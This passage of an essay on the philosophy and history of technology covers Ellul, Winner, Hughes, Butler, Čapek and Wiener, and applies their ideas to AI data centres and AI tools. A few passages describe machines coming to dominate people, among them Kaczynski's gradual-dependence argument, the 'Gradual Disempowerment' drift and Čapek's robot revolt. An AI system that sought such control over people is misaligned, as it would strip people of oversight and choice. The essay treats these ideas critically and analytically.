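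The reply succeeds against Schelsky. The value of the thirty houses is for the people affected to discuss, and an expert who settles it has made a political decision, even if it is called a technical one. The hour at which the weavers start work in Engels's mill is likewise a norm, although technical rules govern the steam pressure.

Habermas's argument against Marcuse succeeds only in part. He was right that nobody had described a workable science without technical control. But Gehlen's sequence explains only why people build machines that replace fingers and muscles, not why they build one such machine rather than another. The hand mule and the self-acting mule both took over work from the spinner's body, but only the self-acting mule was a response to strikes. Technology in general may be a project of the species even though a particular machine is the project of a class. Habermas's distinction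 is also harder to apply to machines than to rules, because a machine can enforce a norm. When software sets a clerk's pace, her manager's expectation appears to her as a fact about the software. Andrew Feenberg, a student of Marcuse's, later made this weakness the starting point of his own theory.

Habermas's remedy is also incomplete. He wanted citizens to discuss openly what technology should be for, and he saw some hope in the student protests of the time. Discussion can show that something presented as necessary is not, but it cannot by itself remove the pressure of competition. Wedgwood and the other potters agreed with one another and still needed a law, which Parliament could pass. Two governments in an arms race may reach the same understanding through open discussion, but they have no parliament above them to pass such a law.

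## How technique selects and enlarges itself: Jacques Ellul

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) argued that social interests no longer decided where technical progress went, whereas Habermas, writing fourteen years later, thought they still did. Ellul taught law at Bordeaux, and his book, *La Technique* in French, attracted little attention when it came out. The novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American research centre in 1961, and an English translation followed in 1964. Ellul tried to explain how efficient methods could spread and multiply without any owner, official or voter directing the process.

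### What Ellul took from Marx and what he left out

Ellul came to the subject through Marx. At eighteen he was studying law and supporting his family because his father had lost his job. He borrowed *Capital* from a library and found in it an explanation of the misery around him (Van Vleet, *Ellul and Marx*, 2018). In 1947 he published an article whose title means "Wanted: a new Karl Marx!" (*Rognon bibliography*, 2025).

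In *Perspectives on Our Age* (2004), a reissue of interviews first published in 1981, Ellul recalled asking himself what would have struck Marx most if Marx had worked in the twentieth century, and becoming convinced that "technique is the element that would have caught his attention". A Soviet factory and an American one seemed to him exactly the same, so the difference in ownership could not explain what they shared. This similarity is weaker evidence than he thought, since Soviet planners had bought many of their factory designs from American firms.

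Ellul kept Marx's idea that what people make can come to rule them. Van Vleet notes that Ellul also kept the concept of alienation, but made technique its main cause instead of capitalism. He no longer thought one could explain the process by pointing to the class that profits from it. In *Presence in the Modern World* he listed the "autonomous rise of technique" among the forces that shape civilisation much more than ownership of the means of production does. *Technique and the Economy*, a chapter on his thought, reports his complaint that Marx had looked almost exclusively at factories, transport and commerce, while technique reaches into every part of society.

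Ellul thought that classes still existed, and in the interviews he spoke of a new ruling class of people who control techniques. He also described his campaign against development on the Atlantic coast of Aquitaine, in which he accused officials and owners of capital of claiming technical necessity to force their projects through. This accusation makes sense only if the projects were avoidable. His campaign therefore relied on a distinction between real and pretended necessity, which his theory makes hard to draw.

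### The one best way

Ellul defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. He added that the efficiency is absolute only for a given stage of development. A power-loom is technique, but so are a filing system, an athlete's training programme and a police procedure for questioning suspects. Ellul thought machines had become only a small part of it. *Ellul and Technique*, an introduction on the website of the International Jacques Ellul Society, explains that he traced technique back to the Fall of man, but thought its place in life changed dramatically in the eighteenth century, when people began to look for the most efficient means.

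The first feature of modern technique that Ellul analysed at length is automatism. He argued that once someone has measured the results of two methods, choosing between them is like deciding whether 4 is greater than 3. The person who appears to choose only records the answer, and a machine could do that instead.

Ellul also thought that technical methods drive out non-technical ones. A politician who relies on flair will sooner or later face an opponent who has a method. Ellul credited Lenin with turning politics into a technique that allowed even a mediocre politician to get a fairly good result. Rivals must then adopt technique too or keep to their old ways and lose. In the same way, Ellul thought the only effective reply to propaganda was more propaganda.

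Ellul often wrote as though technique had a character, and at the end of his chapter on these features he said he had sketched "the psychology of the tyrant". But he also insisted that technique has no aim and develops in a purely causal way. Without the metaphor, his claim is that people do all the selecting, but the results leave them only one option.

### Two laws and a kitchen sink

Ellul called the second feature self-augmentation, or self-enlargement. Most progress, he argued, comes from small improvements by thousands of people, such as teachers adjusting a lesson or workers putting ideas in a factory's suggestion box. Once enough of these have accumulated, anyone with the right training can take the next step. He stated two laws:

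1. In a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible.
2. Technical progress tends to follow a geometric progression, not an arithmetic one.

An arithmetic progression adds the same amount each time (2, 4, 6, 8), while a geometric one multiplies by the same amount (2, 4, 8, 16). Ellul expected technique to grow geometrically because techniques combine. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the techniques roughly quadruples the pairs. Techniques also move from one field to another. Mathematicians developed operational research to help with military decisions, and people soon applied it to decisions of every kind.

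In one of his examples, people make housework easier by installing a unit in the sink that lets them wash food scraps down the drain. The scraps pollute the river, and the bacteria that break them down need a lot of oxygen. The city takes its drinking water from the river, so it has to purify the water, and engineers have to find a way to put oxygen back. This fits the first law, because the city adds a treatment works and leaves the sinks as they are. It also fits the second, because one convenience has created work for several trades, and a method of aerating a river may later be useful on a fish farm.

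Rotting scraps use up oxygen as a matter of chemistry, but the city decides whether to treat the river or forbid the units. New York forbade them in much of the city from the 1970s until 1997 to protect its sewers. The ban stopped the sequence at its first step for more than twenty years, and New York's civilisation did not collapse, though a defender of the first law can point out that the ban ended.

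The second law has a different weakness. The number of pairs measures what inventors could try, and most pairs, such as a loom and a submarine, are useless. Someone also has to try them. Ellul wrote that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. At that rate, 1,000 of them would have become about 33 million, and after another century they would number more than 30 billion, several times the world's population. Ellul admitted that any single technique may meet a barrier and claimed limitless progress only for techniques taken together. Even so, growth that depends on ever more inventors must slow down unless something other than people does the inventing.

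### From the loom to the ministry

Ellul also argued that each technique makes the next one necessary. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so they needed more yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny supplied it, but soon there was more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom. Ellul extended the chain beyond textiles. Factories needed banks to finance them and transport to carry their goods. Workers crowded into cities and were miserable, so they needed mass entertainment. The state had to coordinate all this, and it needed propaganda to make people cooperate willingly.

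The textile inventions were linked, but calling those links "necessary" is too strong. About thirty years passed between the shuttle and the jenny, during which employers who wanted more yarn could hire more spinners. The high price of yarn gave Hargreaves a reason to invent the jenny, but it didn't guarantee that anyone would. The later links are weaker still, since weaving doesn't depend on cinemas as it does on yarn.

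Ellul argued that because techniques are linked, nobody can keep the good ones and discard the bad. He held that technique is itself a method of use and that each method has one correct application, so he rejected the common view that technique is harmless and only its use is at fault. A man who drives his car into his neighbours, he wrote, is committing a crime, not using the car in the technical sense. This argument does not rule out refusing a technique altogether, since a government can decline to make a poison gas even if the gas has only one correct application.

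Ellul expected technique to spread everywhere. He wrote that the United States showed what France would be like in thirty years and China in perhaps eighty. War and trade had carried Western machines abroad, and conquered peoples adopted them partly to throw out their conquerors. Within each country, technique was moving from the factory into sport, childbirth, music and rest. He thought regional differences would survive mainly as adjustments technicians made for climate and population.

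The last feature is autonomy, by which Ellul meant that neither morals nor politics governs technique. His example is a police force that becomes more efficient as it frees itself from legal restraint. He argued that the force reaches its highest stage when the legislature makes that independence legal.

Ellul considered the objection that a state can intervene, and answered that it does so in one of two ways. If it acts on sentiment or theory, the intervention has little or no effect. If it acts on political technique, the result is merely a combination of two techniques. This answer leaves no possible result that could show a government had controlled anything. If a law against brutal questioning fails, its failure confirms that technique is autonomous. If the law succeeds because inspectors enforce it competently, their competence counts as technique, even though the law has protected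 suspects.

### A helmsman with only one course

In Marx's account, a human master controls the machine. Winner points out that in Ellul's account this master becomes redundant, because anyone in charge must make the same choices. A new owner, a workers' council or a revolutionary government would each find only one efficient method available and adopt it. Ellul compared the human contribution to a coin in a slot machine, which starts the operation without taking part in it.

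This is a strong form of the system claim. On this view, a ruling class may still profit, but replacing that class would not change the direction technique takes.

The comparison with a helmsman suggests that Ellul's argument may overlook the choice of goal. Every competent pilot steers much the same course through a narrow channel because the rocks leave no alternative, but this is true only because they are all making for the same port, which someone chose.

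### Efficient at what?

Efficiency is what a method yields compared with what it uses up, so someone must decide what to count. Suppose one loom weaves 50 yards a day and needs its own weaver. A second weaves 40, but one weaver can tend two and so produce 80 yards. A third weaves 30 and is quiet enough for the weavers to keep their hearing. The first is best for a mill short of looms and the second for a mill short of weavers, while weavers who owned the mill might prefer the third. Arithmetic can't determine whether to count yards per loom, yards per weaver or years of good hearing, even though four is certainly greater than three.

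Some of Ellul's own examples support this objection. He mentioned industrialists who had concentrated production in huge plants and then tried to disperse it, and others who gave up high output for steadier output. He said this involved no choice, because the old method had proved less efficient from "another point of view". But adopting that point of view was a choice.

Ellul also described firms that bought the patents on new machines and never used them, and buyers who acquired England's largest glass factory in 1933 and destroyed it. In these cases profit prevailed over efficiency, as Marx would have expected. Ellul replied that capitalism was obstructing technique and that technique would crush it. Seventy years later, private firms still hold unused patents. Voters have also rejected working techniques, as Austrians did with the nuclear plant at Zwentendorf.

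Ellul's best reply is that people who ignore efficiency lose to people who don't. This is convincing for armies and for mills with competitors, but in those cases the driving force is rivalry. A weaver-owned mill with a guaranteed customer could install the quiet looms and survive.

Ellul thought people had come to treat technique as sacred, which would explain choices that rivalry does not, such as a household buying a waste unit for its sink. When a union leader said that productivity was a scourge in a recession, he was fiercely condemned. Ellul wrote that progress becomes automatic when modern man "renounces control over it", which makes the process depend on people's attitude towards it.

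Ellul treated rivalry and reverence for efficiency as one necessity, but they need different remedies. People who stop revering efficiency can keep their food scraps out of the river whatever their neighbours do, while a government that stops revering it still has to worry about a neighbouring country's army. Treating the two as one makes Ellul's system look more closed than his evidence shows.

### A system that cannot correct itself

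Ellul had another answer to anyone who pointed to a technique that people had refused. He said that rejecting one technique means applying another whose remote effects nobody knows, and that by the time the harm is plain, it is too late to prevent it.

Ellul developed this view in a second book, published in 1977 and translated as *The Technological System* (Ellul, 1980). He argued that technology had since become a system, and he devoted a section to "The Absence of Feedback". When a room gets too hot, a thermostat corrects the cause by turning down the heater. A technical society, in Ellul's view, lacks this kind of feedback, so it leaves the heater on and installs a fan. Each repair adds to the system, as the treatment works did on the river, and nothing inside the system acts on the original cause.

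The removal of lead from petrol partly supports Ellul's view. It came decades after the first warnings, and many American refiners replaced the lead with an additive that leaked into groundwater. But governments did act on the source, and the amount of lead in children's blood fell sharply. Ellul could reply that doctors and legislators made this correction from outside the technical system. That would preserve his claim about feedback, but he would have to give up his claim that politics has no power over technique.

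Critics often called Ellul a fatalist. In his foreword to the 1964 American edition, he answered that he was describing a probable course, as a doctor does for a disease. He named three events that could prove him wrong: a general war, intervention by God, or a growing number of people who saw the threat to their freedom and resolved to upset the course of events. He offered no programme, and wrote that the first act of freedom was to become aware of the necessity. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it unjust to treat him as a doomsayer, since his other writings contain a message of freedom and hope. This is a fair defence of Ellul as a person, but his hope has no place in his sociology, and he said that sociological analysis could not take such possibilities into account.

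Readers often pair Ellul with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose essay "The Question Concerning Technology" also appeared in 1954. Both mention hydroelectric power. Ellul used it to illustrate how an artificial world absorbs the natural one. Heidegger, writing about a power station on the Rhine, argued that to build one there, people must already see the river as a supply of energy on call. He thought modern people saw forests, soil and finally one another in the same way, and he called this way of seeing *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing". His claim does not depend on technology growing, since a society that had stopped inventing could still regard everything as a resource. Refusing a technique does not refute the claim either, because the Austrians who voted against their nuclear plant may still have seen the Danube as a source of electricity.

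### From Ellul to Kaczynski and Joy

Ellul's ideas reached computing partly through Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people and injured twenty-three with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. Kaczynski's brother said Ellul's *The Technological Society* had become Kaczynski's Bible. Kaczynski recalled in 1998 that he had been delighted to find someone saying what he already thought.

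In his manifesto, which *The Washington Post* printed in 1995, Kaczynski imagined machines that could do everything better than people. He thought people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice but to accept every decision the machines made, even if people never deliberately handed over power and the machines never seized it. People would let machines decide more and more because the results were better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

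Kaczynski's argument resembles Ellul's automatism, with machines making the choices as well as doing the work, though he may have reached the idea independently. It also has the same gap, because "better results" means nothing until someone specifies what counts as better. The two men disagreed about the remedy. Kaczynski wanted a revolution to destroy industrial society. Ellul wrote in 1964 that getting rid of technology was not the question, and he told Christians to refuse violence, as Van Vleet notes.

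The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in a 1999 book. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found it there and was troubled to learn that Kaczynski had written it. He quoted it at length in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in *Wired* in 2000. Joy considered Kaczynski a murderer, but thought the argument deserved an answer. Joy's answer was that researchers should give up the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, a course that Ellul's first law would rule out. Kaczynski's argument has since become common in writing on AI risk, often without his name. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar drift, driven mainly by competition.

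Recent scholars have also applied Ellul to AI. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025) uses him to criticise AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. It contrasts him with the American historian Lewis Mumford, who thought people could still redirect technology towards democratic ends, while Ellul saw only a process that reinforces itself. AI scribes are a good test of the two views. A clinic that measures minutes per note will prefer the program, but if its doctors work out what is wrong with a patient partly by writing the note, the program may make diagnosis less efficient. The clinic can choose whether to measure minutes or diagnosis, as Mumford would expect, unless pressure from an insurer or a rival clinic already forces it to prioritise minutes.

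*Normativity and Productivism* (2026) makes a similar criticism of AI tools that translate sign language. Following Ellul, it argues that technique reduces communication to the transfer of measurable data, and so loses much of what a signed conversation contains. It also takes up his view, from a 1988 book, that a computer cannot be intelligent because it has no imagination, dreams or fears. His theory of technique does not depend on that view, since a method can displace people without being intelligent. A hospital may replace its interpreter with a program because the program costs less per appointment. The Deaf patient might have measured how much was understood instead, but may have had no say in what the hospital measured.

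## How goals are changed to suit the machinery

Langdon Winner thought that Ellul had noticed something real but had built a theory around it that nothing could refute. In *Autonomous Technology* he remarked that readers refute *The Technological Society* in dozens of ways and then lose sleep over it. He tried to keep what disturbed them but dropped the idea of technique as a single force at work everywhere. He looked instead for processes that anyone could observe in a power company or a space agency. People take part in these processes at every stage, and Winner insisted that they still steer the technology, but he thought their relation to it was not the one most people imagine.

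Winner used the term reverse adaptation for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He thought the opposite process, which people usually imagine, was rare in large systems because hardly anyone takes part in the whole of it. In that process, someone chooses an end, picks a tool, uses it and judges the result by the original end. In a large system, one group designs the equipment, another runs it, and the customer sees only the finished product.

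### From lighting homes to filling the power station

Suppose a town builds a 1,000-kilowatt power station to light its homes, and the lamps use its full output for four hours each evening. Interest, wages and upkeep come to $100 a day whether the station runs or not, so each of the 4,000 kilowatt-hours it sells has to cover 2.5 cents of these costs. Then the manager finds a factory that will buy 500 kilowatts for eight hours during the day. Sales double, and the fixed cost of each kilowatt-hour falls to 1.25 cents.

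The manager now judges the station by how much of its capacity is in use. He opens a showroom for electric ovens, and householders who had wanted only light buy them and cook in the early evening, when the lamps are on. The station can't meet the new peak, so the town builds a second one. The second station stands idle for most of the day, so the manager looks for more customers.

A town might build power stations to light its homes, then look for other uses for electricity to keep the stations busy. Each step makes sense, and householders get cheaper light. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company from the 1890s, did much the same, selling cheap power to streetcar lines and factories to fill the hours when the lamps were off.

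In this example, the goal changed largely because of how the manager measured success, and Winner thought measurement often had this effect. American colleges wanted to know how well schools had educated their applicants, but the machine-scored tests they relied on registered only pencil marks in boxes. Teachers concentrated on what the tests covered, and an official of the testing organisation reported their warning that schools wouldn't value writing unless the organisation tested it. The College Board added an essay to its main test in 2005 and made it optional in 2016. People could still change the measure, but teachers had judged whether writing mattered by whether it was tested.

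### Five ways of escaping a purpose

Winner listed five ways in which large organisations free themselves from the purposes that are supposed to guide them. He often wrote as though "the system" chose these methods, though managers, engineers and officials do the choosing. There are documented cases of each, some of them his own:

1. They control their markets. In 1924 the leading manufacturers of light bulbs formed the Phoebus cartel, which set the life of a household bulb at 1,000 hours and fined members whose bulbs lasted too long.
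2. They influence the politicians and regulators who are meant to control them. As Winner was writing, it emerged that the aircraft maker Lockheed had bribed foreign officials to secure sales. A Tokyo court convicted a former Japanese prime minister in the affair in 1983.
3. They look for a new mission when the old one is over. After the moon landings, the American space agency NASA needed a reason to keep its engineers and equipment together. It proposed a reusable shuttle, and planners spoke of dozens of flights a year. The shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years.
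4. They create the needs they serve. In 1956 American power companies and appliance makers began a campaign called "Live Better Electrically". Winner noted that in the 1970s power companies were advertising luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis.
5. They find a crisis. In the late 1950s US Air Force estimates suggested that the Soviet Union was moving far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful.

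The light bulbs and the bribes are weak evidence for Winner's argument, because the companies wanted profit throughout. Only the public's purpose suffered, and a Marxist would say that the owners got what they wanted. Winner expected this objection and answered, much as Ellul had, that new owners would have to take roughly the same steps.

NASA fits his argument better because it had no owner to enrich, although its contractors did profit from the shuttle. The missile gap also fits, because the United States installed about a thousand new missiles after the gap turned out not to exist. But the Soviet Union was a real rival, and that alone might have led Washington to build them.

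Winner's cases show that reverse adaptation happens, but not that it is normal. He suggested that someone might work out how much of the federal budget followed each pattern, but said that this was not his purpose.

Ellul expected the state to end up co-ordinating every technical system from the centre. Winner disagreed, arguing that organisations strong enough to manage their markets and regulators would also be strong enough to resist a central planner.

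### Why stopping becomes expensive

Reverse adaptation matters more because people can't easily switch a system off. Winner explained this difficulty with the technological imperative, the idea that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. A car needs fuel, repair shops and paved roads, and each of these needs its own suppliers. Some of these requirements create new shortages. Donor hearts, for example, became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them.

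Ellul had described similar links as part of technique's self-enlargement. Winner thought there was nothing mysterious about them and compared them to the obligations that come with having a child. The links also gain moral force. Once people depend on electricity to keep warm and store food, someone who opposes a new power station seems to be asking them to go without.

People must supply what a system requires, however, only if they want the system, and how much of it they want can change. American demand for electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year before 1973, enough to double every ten years, and utilities ordered power stations to match. Then prices rose, growth slowed sharply, and the utilities cancelled more than a hundred nuclear reactors. The country still had enough electricity, so what planners had treated as a requirement was partly a forecast.

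Stopping was still expensive. In 1983 a public power agency in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors it had abandoned.

### BASF and the Gasoline Agreement

The historian Thomas Hughes studied how such costs build up. He called the result technological momentum, and introduced the idea in a 1969 article on high-pressure hydrogenation in Germany. Hydrogenation combines a substance with hydrogen.

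The chemical firm BASF began making ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen in 1913, using a process that Fritz Haber had discovered and Carl Bosch had adapted for industry. The process required compressors, catalysts, steel vessels that could withstand about 200 atmospheres, and people who knew how to run them safely. Ammonia went into fertiliser and, during the First World War, explosives. In 1917 BASF opened a second large works at Leuna. After the war, the army stopped buying explosives, but the firm still had its plant and its specialists.

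They looked for other things to make at high pressure. In 1923 the chemist Matthias Pier succeeded with methanol, and within six months the process was running on an industrial scale at Leuna, according to Pier (1942). Friedrich Bergius had patented a method of turning coal into liquid fuel in 1913, and Pier found a way to use it on a large scale. BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung* records that the first tank car of petrol made from coal left Leuna in 1927. By then BASF had joined five other large companies to form IG Farben.

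Hughes argued that the firm continued with high-pressure chemistry because that made the most of its equipment and its people's skills. The specialists had a solution and looked for problems that fitted it, much as NASA did after the moon landings.

Making petrol from coal turned out to be a poor investment for IG Farben. The company had expected oil to run short, but new oilfields and the Depression made oil cheap. HKW's *The Magnifying Glass* describes how the project's costs nearly ended it, while the Nazi Party agitated against the company and denounced Bosch, who ran it, as a liberal. IG Farben nevertheless signed the Gasoline Agreement with Hitler's government in December 1933. The company agreed to expand Leuna's output to about 350,000 tons a year, and the state guaranteed a price that covered its costs.

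By 1943 Leuna was producing more than 600,000 tons a year. The Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits the coal hydrogenation works with keeping Germany fighting. IG Farben also forced prisoners to build a chemical works at Auschwitz, and in 1948 a tribunal at Nuremberg convicted thirteen of its managers.

Momentum explains why the company wanted a guaranteed buyer, but it doesn't explain everything that happened. Krammer (1978) points out in *Fueling the Third Reich* that Germany had plenty of coal and little oil, so its governments had a reason to want petrol from coal whatever BASF's engineers were doing. The technology didn't require a dictatorship either. Imperial Chemical Industries opened a similar works at Billingham in 1935, after Britain's elected Parliament had promised tax advantages for home-produced fuel. Leuna's momentum meant that a working plant and experienced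 staff were available when Hitler wanted fuel, and that their employer badly needed a customer, but its managers still had to decide to sign the agreement.

### How momentum differs from autonomy

Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises Hughes's view that a technology's course always depends on social pressures and constraints as well as on what is technically possible. The technology gains inertia later, once people have installed it widely and engineers have specialised in it. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?* places Hughes between technological determinists, who think technology shapes society, and social constructivists, who think the reverse. Hughes thought each was partly right, with society having more influence over a young system than over an old one.

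His history of electricity is evidence against Ellul's claim that technical people everywhere demand the interconnection of electrical networks. Before the First World War, London had some 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies. Engineers knew how to connect the networks, but local authorities wanted to protect their own powers and works. In Chicago, Insull faced no such obstacle, and one company dominated. Britain began building a national grid only after Parliament passed a law in 1926.

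Hughes attributed momentum to systems rather than single devices. In American Heritage's *We Get Technology We Deserve*, he pointed out that Edison had invented a whole lighting system as well as a bulb. His book *American Genesis* counts people and organisations among a system's parts. An observer can therefore estimate a system's momentum from the money invested in it, the specialists whose skills have no other use, the equipment that can't do another job, and the customers who would suffer without it. Ellul offered no comparable way to tell whether technique was becoming more or less autonomous.

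People and events can also break momentum. *Momentum*, an introduction to the concept, gives two examples of systems whose paths look fixed: an electricity industry committed to huge central generators, and American car makers committed to large vehicles. But General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009, and solar power has since become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity. *Momentum* also explains path dependence, an idea from economics, as the impossibility of returning to an alternative once people have rejected it. Solar power suggests that this is too strong, since people do sometimes return to rejected alternatives, though it may be slow and expensive.

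The Society Pages objects to the word "momentum" because it suggests movement, and many of these systems are stuck. Programmers use the term "lock-in" when new work has to fit old software. The objection is fair, and both conditions existed at Leuna. Its staff kept moving to new products, but the money already invested in the plant made it hard to leave high-pressure chemistry.

### AI data centres as a test

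AI data centres, which house the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, are a chance to look for momentum in a young system. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported after the first-quarter results of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025. These sums cover more than data centres. The largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

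Several of Winner's processes are already visible in AI. An AI data centre costs a great deal before anyone uses it, so its owner, like the manager of the town's power station, gains by keeping it busy. In January 2025 Google and Microsoft added AI assistants to office software subscriptions and raised the prices, so many customers got assistants they hadn't asked for. That could be a created need, or just a new product that some people will like. The technological imperative is easier to see in Microsoft's 2024 agreement to buy power for twenty years from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which gave the reactor's owner a reason to restart it after shutting it down.

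Other signs of momentum are weaker. Leuna's pressure vessels could last for decades, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so their owners must keep deciding whether to buy more, though the buildings and power lines last longer. Fewer people would suffer if the newest data centres closed than if the electricity failed, although that will change as firms reorganise their work around AI. The four companies also have nothing like the Gasoline Agreement, under which a government guaranteed a price that covered costs.

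Fast growth alone doesn't prove momentum, since the companies may be building because they expect customers or fear one another. If demand fell short of their expectations, companies responding only to customers would cut back quickly. If they instead kept building and looked for new uses to justify it, as BASF did, Hughes's explanation would be the better one.

The belief that technology is unstoppable can add to the pressure. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but it matters when influential people think it does. An investor who considers AI unstoppable will pay for more data centres, and each one gives more people a reason to continue developing AI.

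### Frankenstein's mistake and Winner's experiment

Winner ended his book with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), which he thought most people knew only from bad films. In the films, a scientist mistakenly gives his monster a criminal's brain, and the monster runs wild. In the novel, the creature wakes, smiles at Victor Frankenstein and stretches out a hand, and Victor runs away. The creature teaches himself to speak and read, frightens people wherever he goes, and finally finds Victor and asks him to do his duty as his maker.

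On Winner's reading, Victor Frankenstein's fault is that he abandons what he has made. At first he believes his creation will be perfect, and later that it is a disaster he can do nothing about. Neither belief gives him a reason to look after it. Winner saw the same neglect in ordinary life, because people want a technology so that they can stop thinking about the problem it solves.

Winner made the creature milder than Shelley did. He wrote that the creature caused a young boy's death unintentionally, but in the novel the creature learns that the boy belongs to Victor's family, calls him his first victim and strangles him. The creature also has needs of his own and can explain them, unlike a power grid. Caring for a grid means tracking its effects on people and giving someone the authority to change it.

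Winner proposed disconnecting a technology to learn what it does. He called this epistemological Luddism, after the machine-breakers, but its purpose was knowledge, and he ruled out smashing machines. A group might agree to give up cars, television or telephones for a time, observe what its members missed, and then decide whether to take them back. A factory or school might also disconnect part of its equipment. He thought the best experiment was to leave a failing system unrepaired and see what people did without it.

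In February 1975 a fire cut off about 170,000 telephones in Manhattan for three weeks. Researchers who questioned residents afterwards found that many had felt isolated, but many had also found life less hectic.

San Francisco voters refused in 1986 to demolish the Embarcadero Freeway, an elevated road along the waterfront. An earthquake closed it in 1989, drivers found other routes, and in 1991 the city began pulling it down instead of repairing it. Chinatown shopkeepers, who lost customers when the road closed, had campaigned to reopen it. Winner wanted people to agree to such experiments in advance, which nobody had asked the shopkeepers to do.

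## How a single machine can defeat its maker's purpose

The English writer Samuel Butler called for the destruction of every machine more than a century before Winner proposed disconnecting a few to see what people missed. Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand and had been reading Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). A Christchurch newspaper printed his letter in June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. The letter is partly a joke, but it gives a serious account of how machines could come to rule people without wanting to. Later writers drew on it for the device claim, the fear that a particular machine will act against its maker's purpose, although Butler had described something broader.

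### How Butler's machines evolve without a will

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* traced machinery from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship afloat. Darwin had argued that living things vary, that some variants leave more offspring, and that small differences add up. Butler thought machines had developed in the same way, except that "subservience to the use of man" took the place of natural selection. He thought the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He compared the small bump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to a vestigial organ, because it had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the hot bowl off the table.

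His argument has four steps:

1. Makers alter their machines, and some alterations are more useful than others.
2. People copy the useful machines and stop making the rest.
3. Over many rounds, machines take over more work, including the regulation of their own movements.
4. People arrange their lives around the machines and can no longer do without them.

None of these steps requires a machine to want anything. Wheat spread across the world in much the same way, because farmers who wanted bread cleared land for it and weeded the fields. Butler expected people to end up like horses and dogs, well fed and kindly treated, because machines would need people to build and repair them.

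An obvious objection is that people do the selecting. Cattle breeders prefer docile animals, and people would soon stop buying machines that disobeyed, so selection for usefulness should make machines more obedient. This is a good reason to doubt that machines will revolt, but Butler hadn't predicted a revolt, and obedience makes a machine more useful and therefore harder to give up. The people who select a machine are also not always the ones who have to live with it. Mill owners chose the self-acting mule, and the spinners had no say. And since buyers choose one machine at a time, nobody chooses the whole collection. Butler's letter therefore supports the system claim, that nobody directs the whole, better than it supports the device claim.

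At the end of his letter, Butler demanded "war to the death" against machines of every sort, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. But people who can't give up all machines may still be able to give up any particular one, just as people who have to eat can refuse a second helping.

In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler turned the letter into part of a novel about a country that had destroyed its machinery after reading a scholar's warning. The scholar fears no existing machine, only "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing. He would destroy the more advanced ones while people still can, though they are harmless. This improves on the letter, because if dependence grows gradually, no single machine will mark the moment to stop. But it also makes any stopping point arbitrary, which Butler saw as comic. The Erewhonians abolished everything invented in the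 previous 271 years, a figure they reached after years of arguing over whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen liked.

The scholar also argues that machines might become conscious. A potato in a dark cellar grows its shoots towards the window, and he asks why, if that is merely mechanical, human action isn't mechanical too. His case for destroying machines doesn't require them to be conscious, because people could come to depend on an unconscious machine just as easily.

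### Čapek's manufactured workers

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920 and first performed in 1921, combined the fear of machines with the fear of a workers' revolt. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a firm that makes artificial workers on an island. The factory makes them from a flesh substitute mixed in vats rather than from metal, and spins their nerves and veins separately. An engineer, the younger Rossum, had designed them as simplified humans, leaving out whatever work didn't require, such as the wish to play the violin.

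Domin, who runs the firm, expects goods to become so cheap that nobody will have to work, a freedom Aristotle had imagined self-working tools would bring. Instead, workers riot against the robots that have replaced them, and governments arm robots to put down the riots. The robots then organise, issue a manifesto addressed to the robots of the world, and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

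In Marx's factory, the loom's owner can use it against the weaver. Čapek's robot is both machine and worker, a product that the firm sells and a labourer with a grievance. Workers in the audience could fear that it would take their jobs, and employers could fear that it would behave like their workers.

The robot revolt in Čapek's play works well on stage but explains little about machines. The robots revolt after one of the firm's scientists has altered some of them to be more like people. Because Čapek gave his machines a will, he didn't need to explain how a machine without one, such as a loom, could defeat its maker. The play better explains why the firm kept making robots. When the besieged directors ask who is to blame, their business manager answers that demand controlled the output, because the whole world wanted robots.

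### Wiener's letter to the car workers

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took Butler's warning more literally. He worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War and afterwards founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was especially interested in feedback of the kind a thermostat uses. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints a passage in which he wrote that automatic factories made the dominance of machines Butler imagined a "non-metaphorical problem".

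In 1949 a large company asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. He would have advised using a small, fast computer to take readings from photocells and thermometers, move the machinery, measure its new position, and adjust. Such a device could eventually run a car assembly line without employees. He turned the company down and wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union.

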